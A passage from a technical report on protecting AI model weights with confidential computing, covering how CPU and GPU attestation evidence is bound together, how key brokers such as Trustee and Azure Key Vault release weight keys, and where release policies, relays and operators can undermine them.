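The order and length of the inputs matter. Fixed lengths prevent an attacker from moving bytes from the end of one input to the start of the next and getting the same hash for different values.

With eight GPUs, the guest can hash each GPU's evidence separately, join the eight hashes in a fixed order, and put a hash of the result in REPORTDATA. A change to any report then changes REPORTDATA. A guest that collected only seven reports would still produce a valid hash, so the verifier has to check that there are eight.

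On Intel machines, the guest can also add each GPU's identity and firmware version to RTMR3, one of the registers that software can extend but not erase. Later quotes would then cover every GPU recorded since start-up, even one the operator had since removed, whereas REPORTDATA covers only the evidence the guest chose to include in that quote.

### Why the hash depends on the guest

The CPU signs whatever 64 bytes the guest gives it and can't interpret them. A matching hash proves that software in the VM had this GPU evidence when it requested the quote, and in effect vouched for it. It doesn't prove that the GPU is attached to the VM.

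In the last row of the table, an impostor in the server passes on a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere. The guest hashes the report, the CPU signs the hash, and every later calculation matches. The guest can detect the impostor only by comparing the key that signed the report with the key used for its encrypted link.

An altered guest could skip all the checks and hash a GPU report that the operator had copied into the VM. REPORTDATA would still match the hash, but the measurements of the VM's software, held in MRTD and the RTMRs, would differ from the expected values. The hash is only as trustworthy as the measured code that produced it, so checking REPORTDATA without those measurements gives a verifier almost no evidence about the GPU.

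The measurements have to cover both the NVIDIA driver and the program that collects the reports, but in CENSUS's test they may not have covered both.

### Manifold Labs and Intel's system

Manifold Labs rents out computing power on servers owned by anonymous, unverified providers. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company and Intel protect customers' work on these machines. The platform, Targon, is in commercial use. It checks the CPU first and adds the GPU's evidence later.

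Each provider downloads a VM image whose disk Manifold has encrypted with a random key. Manifold calculates the expected TDX measurements in advance and stores them with that key in its key broker. When the VM starts, a small program requests a quote before the disk is unlocked, and the broker passes the quote to Intel's service. If the quote is valid and the measurements match, the broker releases the disk key.

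That decision doesn't use any GPU evidence. Manifold's launch script puts the GPUs in Protected PCIe mode, but the provider runs the script on a host it controls. A provider that left its GPUs in ordinary mode could still get the disk key.

The GPU check comes after start-up and repeats about every 72 minutes. An independent participant called a validator sends a nonce. Software in the VM runs NVIDIA's attestation tools and combines the signed GPU results with details of the machine. Patidar and colleagues write that the software then embeds this material in the quote's user data field. That field holds only 64 bytes, so the software presumably puts a hash there and sends the full material alongside the quote. The validator forwards everything to Manifold's broker. The broker has Intel check the quote, then checks the measurements and the NVIDIA results itself. The platform sends customers'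 work to the machine only if every check passes.

Releasing the disk key before the GPU passes its check is reasonable here because the new disk holds an operating system, drivers and Manifold's own software, and the VM decrypts it in memory that the host can't read. A customer's weights arrive after the GPU has passed. This order would be riskier if an owner stored weights on that disk, because the CPU's quote alone would unlock them. The owner would then depend on the approved software to keep the weights off the GPU until the GPU passed its check. The same would apply if a VM saved a customer's weights and then restarted.

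The guest's software must also guard against a replacement GPU in the interval between checks. At 3.5 gigabytes a second, the slowest rate that Asad and Grunseid measured for encrypted transfers to a GPU, 72 minutes is long enough to send about 15 terabytes. If the guest accepted a replacement GPU just after one check, the next check would come too late to protect the weights.

Manifold tries to tie each VM to one machine through its internet address. The broker records the address at the first successful attestation and refuses later requests from any other address. This makes it harder to run a copy of the encrypted disk elsewhere, but the address is weak evidence about hardware because two servers behind the same router can share one. Intel's tokens include an identifier for the physical platform, which would be better to compare. That identifier covers only the CPU side, so it wouldn't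 show which GPUs were attached.

Customers can't yet verify the machines for themselves, so a model owner on Targon relies on Manifold to apply the checks. Patidar and colleagues leave customer verification to future work. They also describe no attempts to defeat the system, for example with a GPU report from another machine.

### Attaching the GPU with TDISP

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) gives the CPU's trusted hardware and firmware control over how a device joins a confidential VM. It comes from PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains the PCIe standard. Intel's version is TDX Connect, in which the TDX module manages the process. AMD's version is SEV-TIO, in which the security processor's firmware manages it.

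1. The trusted component authenticates the device over SPDM and sets up encryption on the PCIe link.
2. The host assigns the device to a VM. The trusted component then tells the device to lock its configuration.
3. The VM receives the device's certificates and measurements, along with a description of the locked interface. It can check them itself or send them to a remote verifier.
4. If the VM accepts the device, the trusted component starts the interface and the CPU lets the device read and write the VM's private memory.
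5. If the host later changes a locked setting, the device goes into an error state and stops handling the VM's data.

The host still chooses which GPU to offer, but it can't swap it for another undetected after the VM has accepted it, because an impostor can't complete the authentication and a device that relays the encrypted traffic can't read it. TDISP also removes the need for the bounce buffer.

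TDISP protects the connection to the GPU on the machine, but a remote owner still needs evidence of that protection. The CPU's ordinary quote has no field for the GPU, so the guest must send the GPU's evidence and commit to it with a hash, as before. The owner also relies on measured guest software to refuse a bad device in the fourth step. TDISP therefore strengthens the weakest part of the hash method, which is the guest's knowledge of which GPU it is using, but the hash is still needed.

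Most owners can't use it yet, because Hopper and Blackwell still relied on the bounce buffer with the 590 driver. On those systems, the guest's driver has to connect the GPU's identity to the link.

### The Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA token

A relying party can leave hash comparison to a verifier and read the result. In July 2026, Kostal and colleagues published a second revision of their draft format for Azure verifier results. A single token in this format contains a separate sub-result for the Intel CPU, the guest operating system and each GPU. It also contains an overall status and a temporary public key for sending secrets into the VM.

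Under the draft, a relying party should release a secret only when the verifier has established that every component in the token is trusted and bound to the others. If one of eight GPUs fails verification, for example, the relying party should withhold the key to the weights.

The `ear_all_submods_bound` field, which records the binding, is optional. A token can omit it and still follow the format, but the relying party then can't apply the rule. A key broker should treat a missing field like "unknown" and refuse to release the key.

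A value of "true" also doesn't show how the verifier reached its conclusion. The draft's sample token has the value "true", but its GPU nonce differs from the nonce at the top of the token, and it lacks the optional field for a nonce shared by all the parts. The sample includes the CPU's REPORTDATA but doesn't identify the values it was derived from. An owner would need to ask the verifier's operator whether "true" means that a GPU hash matched, that TDISP attached the device, or something weaker.

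Two GPU fields could help an owner investigate. One gives the public key that verified the GPU's report, which software in the VM could compare with the key behind its encrypted link to the GPU. The other gives the report's purpose. NVIDIA's verifier uses different values for a GPU that exchanges data through a bounce buffer, one attached with TDISP, and one that answered over a separate management channel. The sample has the bounce-buffer value, so an owner that requires TDISP can reject it. Any owner should reject a report made only for infrastructure management.

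### An "affirming" result for an outdated CPU

The sample's overall status is "affirming", the format's term for a favourable result. Each of the three sub-results is also "affirming", but the fields below them include several things that could make a model owner refuse:

| Part of the sample | Status | Details in the lower fields |
|---|---|---|
| Intel CPU | Affirming | Patch level "OutOfDate", with two Intel security advisories |
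| Guest operating system | Affirming | Enforcement of code signing turned off |
| GPU | Affirming | Two groups of measurements with no reference value |

The verifier finds the patch level by comparing the CPU's version numbers with Intel's list. It then sets the status by applying a policy, here `tdx-default-v1`, that decides whether that level is acceptable. A default policy has to suit many customers, and some may tolerate an old patch for a few weeks to avoid an outage, but an owner about to release a valuable model may not want to accept that risk.

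The overall status can't make up for a lenient policy, because Kostal and colleagues currently prefer to set it to the lowest status of any component, and here the lowest is still "affirming". The more detailed scores don't show the problem either, since the CPU's hardware gets a 2, the same as everything else in the token. A relying party therefore has to read the patch level itself.

For the GPU, the draft separates measurements that contradict a reference value from those for which the verifier found no reference value. The sample has none of the first kind, but the second kind includes measurements of the GPU's fuses and part of its firmware. These may be harmless, but the verifier has not compared them with a known good value.

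The draft defines the code-signing field in the guest's result as showing whether unsigned programs can load. Allowing unsigned programs may be normal for the Debian Linux system in the sample, which could protect its software in other ways. The result lists only TPM registers 0 to 7, which by convention cover the firmware and the early stages of start-up. An owner who wants evidence about the NVIDIA driver would have to look elsewhere, for example in the RTMRs.

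The sample token has an issue date in October 2022 but becomes valid only in December 2025, so Kostal and colleagues seem to have assembled it by hand. It therefore isn't evidence that Microsoft's service approves outdated machines. But Intel's guide contains a similar example, in which the CPU is "OutOfDate" with six advisories while the overall GPU result is `true`. Intel calls that result the primary field to check for a pass or fail, and its simplest sample policy checks only that field. A developer who copied this policy would accept the outdated CPU, because the field covers only the GPUs. Intel describes most of its samples as fragments to combine into a complete policy. A complete policy should also check the CPU's patch level and measurements.

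Changes to field names can also cause errors. In the May version, Kostal and colleagues recorded kernel debugging in a field called `azurevm_kerneldebug_enabled`. By July the prefix had changed to `tpm`. A policy that rejects a token only when the old field is true might accept a new token from a machine with debugging enabled, because the old field is missing. It is safer to require that the field exists and is false. More changes are likely, because the draft is an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted, and the July version expires in January 2027.

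### Fixed machines and separate GPUs

Under the draft's assumptions, the CPU and GPUs stay the same throughout the VM's lifetime. Adding a GPU while the VM is running (hot-plugging) violates this assumption. The token describes the machine only as it was when the guest collected the evidence, so covering the new GPU requires a complete new attestation. Kostal and colleagues write that someone must block such changes. The host adds devices, but the owner doesn't trust it, so in practice the guest's measured software has to refuse new ones.

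The draft also assumes that GPUs don't share the owner's secrets or other confidential data with each other over links such as NVLink. This simplifies the security argument, because a weakness in one GPU can't expose data held by another. The assumption is difficult to reconcile with models too large for one GPU. At one byte per parameter, the 397-billion-parameter model in NVIDIA's speed test would need at least three B200s.

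The VM can send each GPU its own part of the weights, so the weights don't have to travel between GPUs. But GPUs that share the work on each layer must exchange intermediate results, which come from the user's data. A token might therefore list eight trusted GPUs even though answering the first prompt would violate the draft's assumption.

The draft's assumption makes more sense for Hopper, where this traffic is unencrypted, than for Blackwell, which can encrypt it. A better rule for Blackwell owners would allow sharing among attested GPUs when the links between them are encrypted. The token would then need to show whether that encryption was on and include results for the switches, which the draft leaves out.

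The format doesn't cover the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack because the rack uses NVIDIA's own CPUs, while the draft and Intel's composite tokens describe VMs on Intel CPUs. NVIDIA's product page doesn't explain how a remote owner would confirm that all 108 CPUs and GPUs belong to the same rack.

### Confidential Bare Metal

Every method so far guards against a hypervisor that the model owner distrusts, because the hypervisor decides which GPU the VM sees. With Confidential Bare Metal, the model owner controls the host instead. NVIDIA says that AI labs and model owners "operate and verify the environment themselves".

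The change makes the evidence easier to join because the owner's host software can list the GPUs and collect their reports directly, without an operator-controlled hypervisor that could substitute a device. But the owner now has to trust the whole host operating system and everyone who administers it. An attacker who broke into that system could probably reach the weights, whereas a confidential VM is meant to withstand a compromised host.

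The company that owns the server could still swap a part or connect something to a cable, so the tenant needs proof that the GPUs that signed the reports are the ones in its server. NVIDIA's pages don't describe the CPU's evidence in Confidential Bare Metal or how a verifier would join it to the GPU's. Based on what NVIDIA has published, this mode changes whom the owner has to trust but adds no new method of binding.

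The option will also take time to reach customers. Sina reports that the AI developer Cohere plans to add it to its Model Vault service, and that NVIDIA extended confidential computing at the same time to more server types, including eight-GPU Rubin machines. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, said in October 2026 that it would start with selected bare-metal environments and extend the protection to Kubernetes later. CoreWeave also offers attestation services that let a customer's key-management system release secrets only after receiving valid evidence.

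## How the key is released

A verifier's approval is useful only if the key reaches only the approved VM. The operator controls the machine and its network connection, so it can read, copy or redirect anything the key broker sends. The broker therefore encrypts the key so that only software inside the attested VM can decrypt it.

### The exchange, message by message

NVIDIA's reference design uses Trustee, an open-source verifier and key broker. It comes from Confidential Containers, a project for running packaged programs inside confidential VMs. Slides by Ortiz show the three requests that a guest sends to Trustee, and Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee* describes the services that answer them. The exchange runs as follows:

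1. The guest asks to begin a session, sending little more than the protocol's version number.
2. The broker replies with a nonce and a session identifier.
3. The guest creates a temporary key pair and keeps the private half in protected memory. It then collects CPU and GPU evidence that covers the nonce and the public half.
4. The guest sends the evidence and the public half to the broker.
5. The broker passes the evidence to the verifier, which checks it and issues a signed token containing the result. The broker returns the token to the guest.
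6. The guest presents the token and names the secret it wants, here the key to the weights.
7. The broker applies its release policy. If the request passes, the broker encrypts the weight key to the guest's public key and sends it.
8. The guest opens the message with the private half and decrypts the weights.

All these messages pass through the host. It can read the nonce, the evidence and the public key, but none of these three helps it decrypt the broker's final message.

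In the seventh step, Trustee encrypts the secret with a fresh symmetric key, then encrypts that key with the guest's public key. The broker in Intel's *Key Broker Service* (2024) uses the same two layers. Public-key encryption is slow and works only on short messages, so the symmetric layer lets a broker send secrets of any length.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also run the exchange over TLS. They warn that a guest that fails to check certificates properly could let an attacker intercept its traffic with the key service. If the broker encrypts the weight key to a public key named in the evidence, the attacker still gets only ciphertext. The attacker could pose as the broker and supply a different key, but it wouldn't decrypt the owner's weights. An attacker who replaced both the key and the encrypted file could make the guest run a different model, which would put users at risk. The guest can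 prevent this by checking the broker's certificate against a copy in its measured software. The sample configuration from Confidential Containers connects to the broker over plain HTTP, which has no certificates.

The owner can't take a key back after releasing it. The owner can refuse later requests, but a VM that is already running has the weights in memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline until a VM needs to load the weights. A log could expose an operator that restarts a VM eight times to collect a different eighth of the model on each run.

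### Evidence that an impostor can borrow

Suppose a broker checks the nonce and the measurements but sends the key over whichever connection delivered the evidence. The operator runs the approved VM on one server and an impostor program on an ordinary machine. The impostor connects to the broker, receives the nonce, and passes it to the approved VM. The VM returns genuine evidence, which the impostor forwards to the broker. Every check succeeds, so the broker sends the key to the impostor. TLS doesn't prevent this, because the encrypted connection ends at the impostor.

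Gu, Chen and colleagues (September 2026) call this an endpoint-substitution relay in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. They consider users who send private requests to a protected service. An attacker reads each request, forwards it to the real service and returns the real answer, so the user notices nothing. In key release, the broker is in the user's position because it sends the secret.

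Including a public key in the evidence stops an attacker from impersonating the VM only if the attacker can't get the private key. Some services use one long-lived key for both their TLS certificate and attestation. An attacker who copies that private key can start a new TLS session with a client, sign the session with the stolen key, and ask the real VM for fresh evidence about the public key. The evidence is genuine and contains the right key, but the attacker can read the session.

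Gu, Chen and colleagues compared 14 designs, including their own. In six of them, an attacker who steals the service's ordinary certificate key also gets the private key that the attestation evidence authenticates. Only two designs inherently tie the evidence to the current session.

One of the two is the paper's own system, TLSLatch. At the start of a TLS 1.3 connection, each side normally sends a one-time public value called a key share. TLSLatch puts a hash of the server's key share in the evidence. The client hashes the key share it received, compares the two hashes, and holds back its data until the evidence passes. An impostor that sends its own key share fails the comparison, and one that only forwards the real share can't read the traffic.

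The researchers argued mathematically that TLSLatch is secure, but their tests measured only its performance. They assumed that the approved VM's kernel and TLS software keep the private value inside the VM. On a server with Hygon processors, which have their own form of confidential VM, the checks added about 3 to 6 milliseconds to a small request. Producing a new report for every connection limited the server to fewer than 300 requests a second. A key broker would rarely reach that limit, since a VM needs the weight key only when it loads the model.

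The exchange with a temporary key pair gives similar protection without changing how TLS works. The guest makes the pair for one release and can erase the private half afterwards, so there is no long-lived key to steal. The broker encrypts the weight key separately, so it doesn't matter where the TLS connection ends.

Neither method protects the key if the policy requires only genuine hardware, because the broker would encrypt the key correctly, but for a confidential VM running the attacker's software.

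### Wrapped keys

The data key encrypts the weights. A second key, the key-encryption key, usually encrypts, or wraps, the data key, so the broker doesn't store it in readable form. The owner stores the wrapped copy next to the encrypted weights, where the operator can see it but can't decrypt it.

To load the model, the guest sends the wrapped data key to the broker during the exchange. The broker unwraps the key and re-encrypts it to the guest's temporary public key.

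| Key | What it encrypts | Where its secret part is readable |
|---|---|---|
| Data key | The weights | The approved VM, and the broker during release |
| Key-encryption key | The data key, in storage | The broker or its key store |
| Guest's temporary key pair | The data key, in transit | The approved VM |

Wrapping makes the key-encryption key easy to replace, because the owner only has to wrap the 32-byte data key again and can leave the terabyte of encrypted weights unchanged. Replacing the key-encryption key doesn't help against someone who already has the data key, because the data key still decrypts the weights.

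Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one key in the key service, because anyone who stole that key could decrypt them all. Separate keys are most useful when the copies differ, such as when the owner has adapted the model for each customer. If every customer has the same weights, a thief needs only one of the keys to get the model.

### Encrypting a one-terabyte model

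AES-GCM, the cipher that also protects the link to the GPU, can't encrypt a whole terabyte in one operation. It uses the key and a 12-byte initialisation vector (IV) to produce a long stream of random-looking bytes, and combines that stream with the data. It makes the stream in 16-byte blocks and numbers them with a 32-bit counter. Two of the counter's values aren't available for data, which sets the limit:

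`(2³² − 2) × 16 bytes = 68,719,476,704 bytes, or just under 64 GiB`

A terabyte is 10¹² bytes:

`1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 68,719,476,704 ≈ 14.55`

The owner therefore has to split the weights into at least 15 pieces and encrypt each one separately. A binary terabyte (2⁴⁰ bytes) needs 17 pieces because 16 full ones hold 512 bytes too few.

If software ignored the limit, the counter would repeat and the cipher would use the same stream twice. An attacker could then combine the two stretches of ciphertext to cancel out the stream and learn how the two stretches of weights differ, without knowing the key.

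The same thing happens if two pieces share both a key and an IV. Suppose the owner numbers the IVs 1 to 15, then encrypts an updated model with the same data key and starts again from 1. An operator with both encrypted files can see which weights changed. If the operator obtains one version in plaintext, it can work out the other without a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that large weights make it easier to exceed a cipher's limits, especially when an owner encrypts several models, or the same model repeatedly, under one key. The owner can avoid the problem by using a new data key for each version.

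Owners have good reason to use pieces much smaller than 64 GiB. The guest can't check a piece's AES-GCM tag, which reveals tampering, until it has processed the whole piece, so with 64 GiB pieces it would have to hold a large amount of unchecked data in memory. With 1 GiB pieces, the same model needs 932 pieces, and their 16-byte tags add only about 15 kilobytes in total. The tag should also cover the piece's number and the model's version. Otherwise the operator could reorder the pieces without the guest noticing.

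### Two routes for the result

Either the broker (the relying party) or the guest can send the evidence to the verifier. In the background-check model, as Red Hat explains, the guest gives its evidence to the broker, which passes it unchanged to the verifier. In the passport model, the guest gets the result from the verifier and presents it to the broker.

Intel's broker supports both the background-check and passport methods. For a background check, the broker gets a nonce from Intel's verification service and sends it to the guest. The guest returns a quote, its public key and the nonce. The broker forwards these to the service and compares the resulting token with the policy for the requested key. With a passport, the guest includes the token in its first request, so the broker skips these earlier steps and compares the token with the policy.

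| | Background check | Passport |
|---|---|---|
| Who contacts the verifier | The broker | The guest |
| Age of the result at release | Usually seconds | Up to the token's lifetime |
| If the verifier is down | The broker can't approve a request | Existing tokens work until they expire |

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a service that uses both routes, though it protects users' prompts rather than keys to weights. On AMD machines, the customer-side software sends a fresh nonce, checks the CPU evidence itself, and relies on NVIDIA to check the GPU evidence. On Intel machines, the software accepts a token from Intel's service that is valid for a few minutes, whereas Microsoft's tokens for confidential VMs last eight hours.

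The broker encrypts the weight key to the public key named in the token, so stealing a token doesn't give an attacker the weight key. An old token is still risky because the machine may have changed since the token was issued. In eight hours, an attacker could break into the VM, or the host could reset a GPU and bring it back in ordinary mode.

For model weights, the background check is usually the better choice. Filling a B200's memory takes at least 18 seconds in confidential mode, so an extra exchange with the verifier adds little to the start-up time. Short-lived tokens are a reasonable alternative when the owner's broker can't process hardware evidence.

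Trustee combines the two approaches. The guest sends its evidence to the broker, as in a background check, but gets back a token, which it presents when it requests a secret.

### NVIDIA's design with Trustee

In NVIDIA's reference flow, Kubernetes assigns the owner's program to a suitable server, and software called Kata starts it inside a confidential VM. One component in the VM requests the model key, and another collects the evidence. Trustee runs outside the VM and consists of the key broker, an attestation service that acts as the verifier, and a service that stores reference values. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, the standard set-up forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's verification service.

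In NVIDIA's flow, the software supplier and the operator register the reference values. The model owner should approve these values itself, because an operator that could register any values without approval could make the verifier accept an altered guest.

Trustee uses two policies. The attestation policy compares the evidence with the reference values and gives each device a result. The release policy determines whether those results are good enough for the requested secret. An owner can therefore set stricter rules for the weight key than for a less sensitive secret, such as a password for downloading software.

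The default release policy is too loose for model weights. According to Confidential Containers, it allows any request unless the evidence comes from the sample attester, a tool that produces fake evidence for testing. NVIDIA says the default policy refuses clients that haven't presented valid TEE evidence. Both descriptions can be correct, but an operator could satisfy this policy with its own confidential VM running its own software. The owner must replace the policy before storing a real key.

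The documentation's examples of stricter policies include this condition:

`input["submods"]["cpu0"]["ear.status"] == "affirming"`

It requires a favourable result for the CPU but doesn't check the GPUs. Trustee collects GPU evidence and ties it to the CPU's report with a hash, but a policy containing only this condition would release the key even if a GPU had failed its check. A policy that refuses only when a GPU's result is bad could also miss a GPU in ordinary mode, which might produce no result because the guest's software gathers evidence from the confidential devices it detects. As with Intel's composite tokens, the policy should require a good result for every expected GPU.

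Schambach and colleagues pointed out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a session inside a confidential VM. The design also addresses this weakness. The Kata Agent, a program that manages the software in the VM, follows a policy that can forbid such sessions. The host supplies this policy at start-up, but the CPU's evidence includes the policy's hash, so the broker can withhold the key if the operator has substituted a more permissive policy.

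NVIDIA leaves production deployment to the Confidential Containers project. NVIDIA's walkthrough ends when Trustee refuses a request with fake evidence. That confirms the service is running, but the request would also fail under the default policy. An owner also needs to check that Trustee refuses a genuine confidential VM running unapproved software.

### Azure's secure key release

Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* describes how Azure's key service, Key Vault, can release a key from a hardware security module to an attested TEE. The owner attaches a release policy when creating the key.

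Microsoft's guide for AMD confidential VMs requires both a login and attestation. The owner gives the VM's account only one permission on the vault, which is to release keys. The VM gets a token from Microsoft's attestation service and sends it to Key Vault with proof of its account. Key Vault checks the token against the policy, encrypts the key with a public key from the token, and returns the encrypted key.

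The guide's sample policy has three conditions:

- A particular Microsoft attestation service issued the token.
- The VM runs on AMD SEV-SNP.
- Microsoft considers the VM a compliant Azure confidential VM.

None of these identifies the owner's software, so any compliant VM passes if its account has permission to release the key. The sample token contains other details an owner could test, such as the launch measurement and whether debugging is on. The policy language in the guide can only test whether two values are equal, so an owner can't write "version 8 or later" and has to list each acceptable version.

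The sample token contains nothing about a GPU. An owner could approve only VM software that checks the GPU before loading the weights. The owner could also use a composite token from a different verifier. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* says that such tokens may work if they follow the expected structure, support the OpenID Connect standard, and include the TEE's public key.

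Unlike Trustee, Key Vault encrypts the secret to a key belonging to the VM's virtual TPM. The sample token lists another key beside AMD's claims, but Microsoft notes that Key Vault doesn't use it. An owner therefore appears to depend on the virtual TPM to connect its own key to the AMD hardware.

Azure's guide also uses a different kind of key, one for public-key cryptography. Such a key can't efficiently encrypt a terabyte of weights, so an owner would more likely use it as the key-encryption key. The VM would receive that key and unwrap the data key itself. An attacker who later broke into the VM could unwrap every data key wrapped under the released key. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the key-encryption key stays in the key service and the VM receives only the data key it needs. An Azure owner can limit the damage by creating a separate key-encryption key for each model.

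### Where the broker runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service.

| Location | Who might get the key | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | The provider, or someone who takes over the owner's cloud account | Trusting the provider |
| The owner's machine | The owner's administrators, or someone who breaks into the machine | Building the service securely |
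| Inside a TEE | Someone who defeats the TEE or its software | Keeping the key after a restart |

The cloud service is the most convenient option, but if the same provider also runs the AI server, the party the owner distrusts controls both the server and the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the provider could then bypass the policy and decrypt the weights itself. Attestation would still protect the weights from the provider's ordinary staff and from intruders on the server, but not from the provider as a company.

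The objection is weaker when a bank runs the model in its own building and the owner keeps the key with a cloud company. The bank doesn't control the key service and the cloud company has no access to the bank's server, so the two would have to cooperate to steal the weights, unless the cloud company also obtained a copy of the encrypted file.

An owner that runs the broker on its own machine doesn't have to trust a cloud provider, but has to secure the machine, expose the service to an outside network, and check hardware evidence correctly. Trustee provides much of the software, but by default it stores secrets as files on the local disk, which is unsuitable for valuable keys. It can use a hardware security module instead, but according to Confidential Containers, Trustee can read the secrets stored there back as plaintext, so an attacker who takes over the broker may still obtain the keys.

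A broker inside a TEE can generate the weight key there and never let it out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic think RAND requires the broker to run in a TEE for SL4 and SL5. In their design, the key service shares a TEE with the model, so keys don't have to cross an outside network. However, a confidential VM may have nowhere safe to store a key permanently. One workaround is to keep the VM running all the time and hold the key in its encrypted memory, but a power cut would erase the key. The owner would then need another copy of the weights, or another protected machine that still had the key.

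The broker can also run in a separate TEE on a machine the owner controls. Confidential Containers lists another enclave as one place to run Trustee and is developing official support for running it in its own confidential VMs. This protects the key from administrators of the broker's host, but somebody still has to attest the broker and give it its secrets after a restart.

### The administrator who edits the policy

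An administrator who can change the release policy can get the weight key without defeating attestation. Trustee administrators authenticate with a private key, which the simplest installation method generates automatically and leaves in a configuration folder. Anyone who copies this private key can switch to a built-in policy that allows every request, then request the weight key from an ordinary laptop with fake evidence. Adding the measurement of a malicious VM image to the reference values would be less obvious, because the policy itself would stay the same.

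Running the key service on the owner's machine prevents an attacker who takes over the owner's cloud account from editing the policy. A dishonest employee or someone who steals an administrator's credentials could still edit it, although Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this setup removes the risk of an attacker doing so. NVIDIA's threat model excludes corrupt administrators of the key-release service. The owner can require two people to approve each change, and can send the broker's logs to a system that the broker's administrators can't alter.

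Microsoft's *az keyvault key*, the manual for its command-line tool, describes an Azure option that makes a key's release policy immutable, so nobody can change it later. Policies are mutable by default, and the sample key in Microsoft's guide has the option turned off.

Making the policy immutable helps only if it is already strict. Under the guide's three-condition sample policy, an attacker who controlled the owner's cloud account could start another compliant VM, give its account permission to release the key, and meet the policy without editing it.

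The release policy also applies only to exporting the key, but the guide's sample key can be used to decrypt inside the vault too. If the owner wrapped a data key with it, an account with permission to decrypt could submit the wrapped key and get it back unwrapped, without attestation. The owner should disable decryption inside the vault for this key and monitor changes to its permissions.

An owner that runs its broker in a TEE can build the policy into the measured software. Changing the policy then changes the broker's measurement, and whoever supplies the broker's secrets can refuse to give them to the altered version.

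A fixed policy is harder to correct. If researchers find a flaw in firmware that an immutable Azure policy accepts, the owner can't add a condition to exclude that firmware. The owner has to create a new key-encryption key with a stricter policy, wrap the data key under the new key, and delete the old one. The encrypted weights can stay where they are, as long as nobody has already obtained the data key.

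## What the verifier accepts, and for how long

A key broker can follow its release policy exactly and still send the key to software that leaks the weights, because it can only check measurements against approved ones. The owner of the weights has to decide which measurements to approve, when to withdraw approval, and what to do about machines that already have the key.

### Where reference values come from

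For the owner's own software, reviewers first check the source code to make sure the program uses the decrypted weights only to answer requests. The owner then builds the program and calculates its measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all the parties to be able to audit this code, since the program also handles the users' data. Sharing the code doesn't put the weights at risk, because a well-designed program is a generic loader that contains no secrets and gets the weights from outside. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish its full serving software. Independent auditors could then check that the software doesn't log, export or leak customers' data.

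An audit of the source doesn't cover the compiled program that the machine runs. An attacker who controls the build computer can add a back door while compiling clean code, and the measurement will then match the tampered program.

Reproducible builds let two parties compile the same source on separate computers and check that the results are identical to the last bit. Ordinary build tools often prevent this by adding details such as the time of the build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that every step has to be reproducible, and that the steps are usually compiling the program, assembling it with the files it needs, and packaging the result for the TEE.

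The hashes will differ if an attacker has tampered with only one of the two computers, but they will match if both parties used the same corrupted compiler or library. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that developers were downloading Intel enclave build tools over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced the tools. They advise starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs.

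Some projects take their reference values from a running machine instead. Calimero Network's *Policy Management* describes an automated process that starts a test copy of the company's key service and requests a TDX quote. The process then copies MRTD, the four RTMRs and the patch level into a file of candidates for the release policy. This is convenient, but it records whatever the test machine was running, so if somebody had tampered with the build, the process would propose that build's measurements for approval.

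The owner usually can't rebuild the processors' firmware, so it relies on the manufacturers' signed lists.

| Source of the reference value | What it establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate builds from audited source | The measured program matches the source | A flaw the auditors missed, or a bad tool that both builds used |
| A quote from a test machine | What that machine was running | Tampering with the build or the test machine |
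| A manufacturer's signed manifest | The manufacturer released that version | A flaw in the firmware |

NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires new measurements and a policy change whenever the guest image or inference server changes. An owner that patches its server every month will approve twelve builds a year and must also decide whether to keep accepting the eleven older ones.

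### An accurate measurement of a flawed server

Suppose the approved inference server has a bug in the code that reads users' requests. The operator starts the approved image, every measurement matches, and the broker sends the key. A user then sends a malformed request that lets them run their own code inside the VM. This code reads the weights from protected memory and sends them out over the connection that normally carries the model's answers.

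A bank that runs the model in its own data centre can send it as many malformed requests as it likes. If one of them exploits a bug in the approved program, a new quote would still match the reference values, because the machine did load that program. The hardware would also have kept the host out of the VM's memory throughout.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that, besides requests, programs inside the VM process other data from outside, such as replies from DNS, the service that translates web names into network addresses. The host can forge those replies, so a bug in the code that reads them could let the host into the VM. The Linux kernel and PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, add much more code that could contain a flaw.

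The server may also leak weights through a feature that works as intended. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* warns that an "attested application with an approved export function still has that function". A command that saves a copy of the model to disk might be useful during development, but it should not be in an image that runs on a customer's server.

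A customer could collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model, even from a server with none of these flaws. In C8s, their Kubernetes design, Asad and colleagues list this and bugs in the workload among the attacks that the hardware doesn't address.

An owner can limit what a compromised program can reach. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) runs each participant's code in a separate sandbox inside one confidential VM. A manifest lists the data channels and outputs that each sandbox may use. The VM's evidence covers the manifest, which nobody can change while the VM is running. In tests on AMD hardware, the slowdown ranged from negligible to about twofold, depending on how the program used memory.

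The system is designed for organisations that combine data without trusting one another. The same idea could prevent the code that reads requests from accessing the weights, but the part that runs the model would still need access.

### Firmware with known vulnerabilities

When a manufacturer discloses a flaw in its firmware, the owner has to decide whether machines without the fix can still get the key. Operators need time to test an update and restart their servers, so the owner may allow a grace period during which the broker still accepts the old version.

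Grace periods for updates make sense in an ordinary company, where the administrators want the machines to be secure. In key release, the owner of the weights doesn't trust the operator, who decides when to install the update. A dishonest operator can wait until the last day and, starting from the public advisory, work out how to exploit the flaw in the meantime.

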